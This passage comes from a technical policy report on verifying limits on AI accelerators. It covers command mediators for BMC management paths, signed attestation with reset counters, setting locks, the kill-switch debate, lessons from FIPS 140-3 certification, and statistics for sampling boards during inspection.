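It is hard to get readings that the owner can't falsify. SPDM's signed measurements are a starting point. The protocol is an international standard (ISO/IEC, *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*), and NVIDIA's device-attestation guide (2025) lists measurement requests among the SPDM commands. But a standard format for measurements doesn't guarantee that a manufacturer includes the clock and power limits.

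A bus monitor would give independent evidence. Lattice Semiconductor's *Lattice Sentry I2C Monitor IP Core* compares traffic with a library of patterns, alerts the host to anything forbidden, and can disable the bus. A monitor could miss a command that arrived by another route, so it works best alongside signed measurements.

For servers already in use, replacing the management module and detecting changes would probably be the quickest combination. For new accelerators, permission checks in the firmware and a permanently closed debug port would cover more paths, but only the chip maker could provide them.

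### A policy for each kind of command

Whichever component does the checking needs a list of rules, such as the hypothetical one in the table. "Ceiling" means the highest value that the accelerator's current admission allows.

| Function | Rule | Effect on current admission |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, power and error readings | Allow | None |
| Lowering a power or clock limit | Allow and record | Continues, with the new limit on record |
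| Raising a power or clock limit | Allow up to the ceiling, otherwise hold and check | Suspended during a check |
| Automatic slowdown or shutdown for heat or power | Allow without permission | Continues after a slowdown, ends after a shutdown |
| Reset or power-off | Allow | Ends |
| Firmware update | Require the manufacturer's signature and the policy authority's | Ends when the new firmware starts |
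| Partitioning, error correction or confidential mode | Allow if the agreement permits the new mode | Ends |
| Power smoothing | Record, and check if inspectors rely on power readings | May require renewal |
| Simulated faults | Refuse while an approved workload is running | None |
| Debug access | Keep closed | Reopening removes the accelerator from the scheme |
| Unknown or raw command | Refuse | None |

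Lowering a power limit still needs a record because it changes how much work a given amount of energy represents. Some hardware resets a counter whenever software reads it, so the policy should list each permitted reading individually.

Thermal protection has to work even when the policy authority is unreachable and the mediator has crashed. In a proposal for industrial control systems, Morrison writes that a permission check "fails closed on authority, never on safety", so the check stays out of the path that triggers an emergency shutdown. On an accelerator, the overheating signals and the power brake would have their own wires. An owner would gain little by abusing them, because they can only slow or stop the chip.

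Recovery from a slowdown also has to be automatic. An H100's clock changes constantly with its power and temperature, so admission should depend on the highest clock permitted, not the current speed. Otherwise, the chip would need permission each time it sped up again, which would produce thousands of requests on a warm afternoon.

Requiring the policy authority to sign firmware alongside the manufacturer would give the authority a veto, but it could also delay security patches. The AMI flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 shows why a long review would be dangerous. The manufacturer could give reviewers confidential early access to patches, as companies often do with security researchers. An agreement might also allow an urgent patch to run on the manufacturer's signature alone for, say, 14 days, with a lower performance ceiling until the review was complete. A manufacturer could use this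 exception to help the owner cheat, so the parties would have to weigh that risk against the risk of delaying a patch.

An admission scheme could also speed up patching. In the licensing arrangement that Petrie and Aarne discuss, each licence sets the oldest version of the guarantee processor's rules and software that may keep running. The same method would force a slow operator to install a fix to accelerator firmware. The operator could still ignore the patch until its licence expired, which would be up to three months for a three-month licence.

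Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from *k* of *n* named parties to approve changes to the guarantee processor itself. The processor computes the update's hash, counts valid signatures from different authorised signers, and accepts the update once it has *k*. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a new value within an agreed range would need fewer signatures. The same division would suit accelerator settings. The parties would sign each firmware update but agree on clock and power ranges in advance, so routine changes would need no new vote.

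### Why unknown and raw commands need a default refusal

A list of forbidden commands goes out of date as soon as the manufacturer adds a command that should be on it. If a firmware update introduced a second way to raise the clock, a mediator using the old list would allow it. A mediator using a list of permitted commands would block every new command, including legitimate ones, until someone reviewed it. That would be inconvenient, so the operator would have a strong reason to report it, but an owner who found a missing prohibition might not.

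Raw commands are dangerous because they carry whatever bytes the sender chooses. A mediator might identify the outer command as "write to this bus" without detecting that the bytes inside change a GPU setting. The flaw in OpenStack's Ironic had a similar cause.

Server software already has allow lists of this kind. OpenBMC hosts one for Intel servers that specifies which channels may send each IPMI command. In Mohanan's *Adding KCS-SMM channel restriction to whitelist*, each entry has a function number, a command number and a 16-bit mask with one bit per channel. The mask 0xffff permits every channel, and 0xff7f blocks only channel 7. The list has more than 300 lines, so refusing unlisted commands by default is practical even for a large set of commands. The list is limited as a governance tool because whoever installs the BMC's firmware can edit it.

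An accelerator policy would need more detail than this because the same command can raise or lower a limit. It would also have to check combinations of settings, since a clock speed and a voltage that are each permitted can be unsafe together. The mediator should therefore work out the full configuration that a command would produce and check it.

### One clock change from request to permission

A hypothetical agreement lets H100s run at up to 1.5 GHz. Inspectors estimate total operations from each accelerator's clock ceiling and running time, so every accelerator needs permission for the ceiling it uses. A guarantee processor grants these permissions locally under rules the parties have signed, and it controls the mediator and the interlock.

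One accelerator has just started. The guarantee processor sends it a random number and requests a signed record of its configuration. The record contains the firmware hashes, a clock limit of 1.2 GHz and a power limit of 700 watts. It also shows that partitioning is off, error correction is on and debug access is closed. Finally, it includes a reset counter, currently at 41, which goes up by one at every restart and never goes down.

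The guarantee processor checks each value against the rules, hashes the record, and issues a permission for this accelerator, this hash and counter value 41 that lasts 24 hours. The interlock then starts admitting approved programs.

An administrator later asks the BMC to raise the ceiling to 1.5 GHz. The BMC sends the command, and the mediator holds it and returns a busy status to the BMC. The guarantee processor copies the current record, substitutes the new ceiling and checks the result. If the administrator had requested 1.83 GHz, the mediator would have returned an error, and the accelerator would have kept running under its existing permission.

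Since 1.5 GHz is within the rules, the guarantee processor suspends the permission. The interlock stops admitting new kernels and waits for running ones to finish, which usually takes well under a second. The mediator then forwards the command.

The guarantee processor sends a new random number and requests another signed record. If only the ceiling has changed and the counter is still 41, the processor issues a permission for the new hash and records the time. From then on, inspectors use a peak of about 811 trillion operations a second for this accelerator, up from 649 trillion.

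If the new record differs from what the guarantee processor expected, perhaps because partitioning has also changed or the counter has reached 42, the processor withdraws permission and the interlock admits nothing more. After an unexpected reset, the accelerator can apply for admission again with its new counter value. If a setting changed without a command passing through the mediator, there may be an uncontrolled path, and someone should inspect the machine.

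The reset counter prevents an owner from hiding a temporary switch to a forbidden configuration. The owner could restart the accelerator in that configuration, run something, restart it with the original settings and present the old permission. The hash would match because the configuration was the same as before, but the two restarts would have raised the counter by two.

Current GPUs couldn't complete this sequence on their own. NVIDIA's published examples of what an attestation report contains include neither clock limits nor a reset counter. NVIDIA would have to add both to the report, or the mediator would have to keep its own records, which would be reliable only if they covered every command and reset.

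### The gap between check and use

A signed record describes the accelerator when it was measured, but the approved program runs afterwards. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Suppose there is no mediator and inspectors read the clock ceiling every 30 seconds. An owner who knows the schedule could run the accelerator at 1.83 GHz for 29 seconds and return to 1.2 GHz for the reading. Its clock would average 1.81 GHz, so it could do up to 51% more work than the inspectors calculated, though power and heat would limit the gain on a demanding workload.

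Reading the clock speed at random times makes it harder for the owner to raise it undetected. If the owner raises it a tenth of the time, each reading has a 10% chance of catching it, and the chance of escaping 44 readings is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. At an average of one reading every 30 seconds, 44 readings take about 22 minutes. But the requests for readings mustn't pass through the owner's BMC, which could delay each one while it lowered the clock.

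Locking the settings is better than reading them more often. At the start of a run, the accelerator would lock its firmware, partitioning and security modes, and refuse any increase in its clock and power ceilings until the next reset. The scheme would measure the settings only after they are locked, and then admit the run. If it measured them first, the owner could change them before the lock.

A small gap would remain because the owner could release the lock by resetting the accelerator after the measurement. But a reset interrupts the host link, so the interlock could cancel the permission as soon as the link dropped. The lock also wouldn't stop someone with full debug access or direct control of the voltage.

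This lock would release only at a reset, whereas a further command can apparently turn off NVIDIA's existing setting for rejecting changes. The lock would still have to let operators lower limits to manage power and heat.

The lock would be less of a burden than it sounds, because large training runs restart often. Meta's Llama 3 run had more than eight interruptions a day, and each would have been a chance to install a patch or change a setting. Such frequent restarts also mean that admission has to be automatic. If all 16,000 GPUs had reset at every interruption, the cluster would have needed about 138,000 new permissions a day. Guarantee processors could issue them locally, but a human reviewer or a distant server might become a bottleneck.

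### Is a mediator a remote kill switch?

A component that can withdraw permission can stop an accelerator from doing useful work. In August 2025, NVIDIA argued against building any such power into its chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the argument to David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, and American policymakers were considering tracking requirements.

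In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it creates a single point of failure. His main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption but let the government recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged users' trust. Reber accepts remote functions such as wiping a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls.

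Part of this argument doesn't apply to an openly negotiated scheme. Reber objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but the parties to an agreement would know about the mediator and could inspect its design. IFP argues for developing such hardware in the open for this reason. Anyone who controls the BMC can already use the management path as a remote off switch, and a mediator that checked commands could make that path harder for an intruder to misuse.

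The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. A flaw in the mediator, or theft of the authority's keys, could affect every accelerator in the scheme at once. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that states might try to plant backdoors in flexHEG and use them to sabotage accelerators. Consent is also less meaningful if a government requires the device as a condition of buying chips.

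Sharing control among several parties reduces the danger that one of them will abuse it. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to impose a bad rule, but it also lets fewer parties stop an accelerator by refusing to renew its permission. If renewal takes *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. With five parties, that means three refusals if the threshold is three, but only two if it is four.

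The parties could reverse the default, so that an accelerator keeps running until *k* of them sign an order to stop. A small group could then no longer shut it down by withholding signatures. But the owner controls the accelerator's network connections and could block the order. Expiring permissions avoid this weakness, which makes them attractive for enforcement but also similar to a kill switch.

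*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers having two rival blocs each build a security processor, with the device locking down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly approve something alone, but either could lock the device down by making its own processor disagree. A two-thirds vote among three processors, which Petrie and Aarne mention for the guarantee processor, would prevent that if the blocs could find a third supplier they both trusted.

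Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback set of rules that slows the accelerator but that nobody can revoke. This would limit the damage from a dispute, because a hospital or power company using the chips would keep a reduced service even if every permission lapsed. But nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback rules without the owner's help, and an owner who wanted to break the agreement might refuse.

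A scheme meant only for verification can avoid the problem. If a configuration changed without approval, the guarantee processor would stop issuing certificates of compliance, but the accelerator would keep working. The other parties would learn that something was wrong and could respond through diplomacy or the courts. Owners would accept this more easily, but it would not stop a state that had decided to break the agreement openly.

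## How could an inspector confirm that no open path remains?

An inspector can prove that a path is open with one working command, but proving that every path is closed is much harder because it requires ruling out undisclosed connections and commands. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the host driver exchanges with an H100's control processor, but they relied on codes from NVIDIA's software development kit. Nobody outside NVIDIA appears to have made a similar count of the commands a GPU accepts over its sideband bus or debug port.

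Governments already face a smaller version of this problem when they buy encryption hardware, and their certification standard is a useful model.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets four security levels and takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. Accredited independent laboratories test the modules. According to NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, their evidence comes from the manufacturer's documents, the source code, and tests of the module, including its physical protections.

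The manufacturer also has to write a security policy. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Security Policy Requirements* (Hawes, Calis and Crombie, 2023) sets out its contents. The policy includes a table of every physical port and logical interface, with the data that passes over each, and the ports should match those in photographs of the product. It also lists every service the module offers and who may use it. The manufacturer must name any component it excluded from the evaluation, or write "None" if it excluded none. If a module can let data through unencrypted, the policy must describe the two independent actions that switch on this bypass and how to check whether it is on.

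NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009) allows information to enter and leave a module only at declared points, although NIST retired the draft and the final rules differ in places. The draft treats data, control and status interfaces as separate even when they share a physical port. An accelerator's sideband bus would therefore need to be listed as at least two interfaces, control input for commands and status output for readings.

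The draft treats every physical way into a module for maintenance, including a removable cover, as a maintenance access interface. Secret keys must be erased whenever someone uses one. At Level 1 a technician can erase them by following a procedure, but from Level 3 up the module's own circuits must erase them immediately.

atsec (2019), a testing company, summarises the levels in the final standard. atsec (2024) adds that Level 3 requires uniquely identified seals and either protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or tests of how the module behaves under them.

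| Level | Physical protection | Operator's login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Separate roles |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows evidence of tampering | By role or individual |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, with a response when someone opens a cover or door | By individual |
| 4 | In the 2009 draft, an envelope that detects tampering from any side and erases the keys | By individual, with more than one proof of identity |

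### What carries over to an accelerator

The duty to declare every interface carries over best. An agreement could require the manufacturer to list each pin, bus and command, and to explain any entry marked "reserved". The maintenance rule also suits debug ports because, under it, reopening a port would erase the accelerator's keys.

The agreement would have to say how much of the server the declaration covers. One precedent is the *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. For servers, the profile explicitly includes any management controller that updates the platform's firmware.

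NVIDIA's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, which worked with NVIDIA on the validation. An inspector could sensibly start with the H100's security policy, but the certificate doesn't show that management paths are closed. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering but no automatic response to it. More importantly, the standard protects keys and encryption, so it could allow a documented command that raises the clock speed.

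NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*, which explains when a new hardware variant needs retesting, treats a change in a memory chip's clock rate as irrelevant to security because the rate "does not affect cryptographic calculations". By contrast, a standard for AI accelerators would have to treat clocks, power limits and partitioning as security settings.

NIST's rules on ports are closer to what an inspector needs. If a variant differs only in having more ports of the same type, the laboratory can accept a parts list instead of the device. If some variants have a FireWire port and others don't, the laboratory has to retest, because an external device could use that port to copy the module's memory. A debug connector belongs in the same category as FireWire. But an inspector couldn't accept a parts list from an owner suspected of changing the parts.

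FIPS 140-3 also assumes a weaker adversary. NIST names hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A state trying to escape a limit on AI training might spend far more than a thief would. Conformance may not stop even ordinary attackers, since NIST warns that it is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

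Heat makes Level 4, the highest level, difficult to achieve for an accelerator. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. An accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape the enclosure without leaving a hole for a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through metallised foam while a radio sensor monitors the foam's shape, or keeping the coolant in a sealed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the enclosure's boundary.

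Certification is also slow. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a list of products under test, lists the H100 with the date 22 February 2024 and other products with dates as late as July 2025. If these dates are when testing was registered, the H100 was on the list for at least 16 months. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows another NVIDIA product, the Vera PSC Cryptographic Module, entering review on 16 September 2026 and still in review in early November. NVIDIA can release new firmware within months, so an inspectorate that took 16 months to check each version would never catch up.

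### Comparing a board with its drawings

The physical inspection starts with the board's schematic, which shows how its components connect, and a list of every pin on the accelerator. On an Open Compute Project accelerator module, the inspector must account for 1,376 connector pins. Most will carry power, ground or high-speed data. The inspector should concentrate on the pins for management, reset and testing, and on any that the manufacturer describes as unused.

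The inspector then compares the drawings with sampled boards. A meter can confirm that two points connect, or that a debug pin is unconnected. X-rays can reveal extra chips, but only some of the wiring inside the board, because the copper layers overlap in the image. To see the rest, a laboratory can remove the components and grind the board down layer by layer, which destroys it.

Even after a complete match, the inspector has not examined the inside of the chip. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest building some of the processor's logic on FPGAs, whose regular structure might make a physical alteration easier to notice. But the accelerator's design is a trade secret, so the inspector can only compare a scan of it with a scan of another accelerator, and two matching accelerators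 could both have the same hidden connection.

The drawings themselves might contain a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, while they were being designed. They think such weaknesses could be even harder to find in physical protections, where the science is less developed. They propose an international review in which the designers justify every choice. For a board, reviewers would ask why each management wire is there and have those without a good reason removed.

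### Sending commands that should fail

After checking the wiring, the inspector sends forbidden management commands and checks that the accelerator refuses them. NVIDIA lists 24 settings that a BMC can open or close to host software. The inspector would test each one over the sideband bus, through the driver and through the PCIe mailbox, for temporary and persistent changes, in all three confidential-computing modes. That makes 24 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 432 tests, which a computer could run in an afternoon.

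After each refusal, the inspector should read the setting back, in case the accelerator returned an error but made the change anyway. The inspector should also send a permitted command over the same connection, because the silence from a broken cable looks like a refusal. The inspector must repeat the whole set of tests after a reset and after every firmware update.

These tests cover only the commands on the list. Gu and colleagues could read every address in the H100's control space because there were only about 4.2 million of them. Commands can also carry data, and a hidden function might respond to only one value. Eight bytes of data have 2⁶⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 585 million years. Similarly, a debug port that opens only with a secret token would look permanently closed to anyone without the token.

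Inspectors can also search for open paths by fuzzing, which means sending malformed and unexpected messages and watching for unusual responses. They should use spare boards, since an unknown command might damage the hardware. An independent red team, hired to break in by any means, can search more thoroughly if the manufacturer gives it source code, design documents and boards to destroy. Even without source code, a red team can find serious flaws, as NVIDIA's did in AMI's BMC firmware. But if a red team finds nothing, a different team, or the same team with more time, might still find a way in.

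Formal verification could cover every possible command, including those that nobody has thought to try. Engineers state a property, such as "no message raises the clock ceiling without a valid signature", and use a computer to check a mathematical proof that the code always satisfies it. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on some of the small processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs appears to be formally verified. Aarne and Petrie expect the method to work better for firmware and chip logic than for physical defences. The proof would help an inspector only if it covered the right property and the verified code was the code on the chip. It would also not cover a debug port that could change the code after it was loaded.

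### Readings that should agree

An attestation report can confirm the accelerator's firmware, confidential-computing mode and debug fuses. On the H100 it contains 64 hashed measurements, but a hash doesn't show what was measured, so the inspector also needs NVIDIA's explanation of each one. If the report omits a connection, the inspector can't tell from the report whether that connection exists.

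Outside measurements make the report harder to fake. Suppose an owner declares a clock ceiling of 1.2 GHz. At that speed, an H100 needs at least 13.6 milliseconds to multiply two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices of 16-bit numbers. If the inspector supplies the program and the chip finishes in 10 milliseconds, the clock was above the ceiling, even if the log shows a lower speed. Likewise, a steady reading of 900 watts on a power meter contradicts a declared limit of 700. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sources of data, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them.

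A contradiction between the logs and the measurements is much stronger evidence than agreement, because the owner could lower the clock for the test and raise it afterwards. A path that nobody has used yet leaves no trace in any log or power reading, so consistent records can support a claim about past use but can't show that a path is closed.

### How many boards to inspect

No inspectorate could take apart every board in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. It could inspect a random sample. If the owner has altered a fraction *f* of the boards, each randomly chosen board has a chance of 1 − *f* of being unaltered. The chance that all *n* boards in the sample are unaltered is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of including at least one altered board is

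1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of boards are altered and an inspector tests 300, the chance of finding at least one altered board is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the fleet is much larger than the sample and that the test never misses an alteration.

If the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the alteration on an altered board, *f* effectively falls to 0.5%. The chance of detecting at least one altered board in a sample of 300 falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%, and the inspectorate needs to test about 600 boards to get back to 95%.

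| Boards altered | Boards inspected | Chance of detection with a perfect test | With a test that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 600 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

The second calculation assumes the test misses alterations at random. A real test is more likely to catch some kinds of alteration every time and others never. If X-rays reveal an added chip but not a changed fuse, an owner who changes only fuses will pass no matter how many boards the inspectorate examines.

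Whether 1% is an acceptable threshold depends on the rule. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 1% is 1,000. If those were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they would take about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so 1% might be acceptable under a rule that caps computation at that level. If the aim is to stop anyone copying a model's weights, one altered board could be too many, and a sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

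The inspectorate has to choose the boards itself, without giving the owner time to swap them. It also has to choose them individually rather than by the rack. Picking four complete NVL72 racks would be more convenient and would cover 288 GPUs, but if the owner had put all the altered boards in 1% of the racks, the chance of finding any would be about 4%. A sample also can't include boards that the owner has diverted to a secret data centre, a form of cheating that Aarne and Petrie discuss. To detect those, the inspectorate would need a register of every accelerator and a way to notice when one was missing.

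### When every board has the same flaw

Sampling finds boards that differ from the approved design. If the approved firmware has a flaw that opens a management path, every board has it and still matches the reference. In the formula, the test's chance of detecting the problem is zero, so inspecting 3,000 boards is no better than inspecting 300. The same applies to an undocumented command or a backdoor in the chip's design.

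A shared flaw is present on every board, so a red team needs only a few boards to look for it. The inspectorate could therefore quickly check most boards in the sample for differences and spend most of its expert time on a handful of boards and the firmware source code. Its confidence about shared flaws would depend on how well those experts searched, which can't be calculated with a sampling formula.
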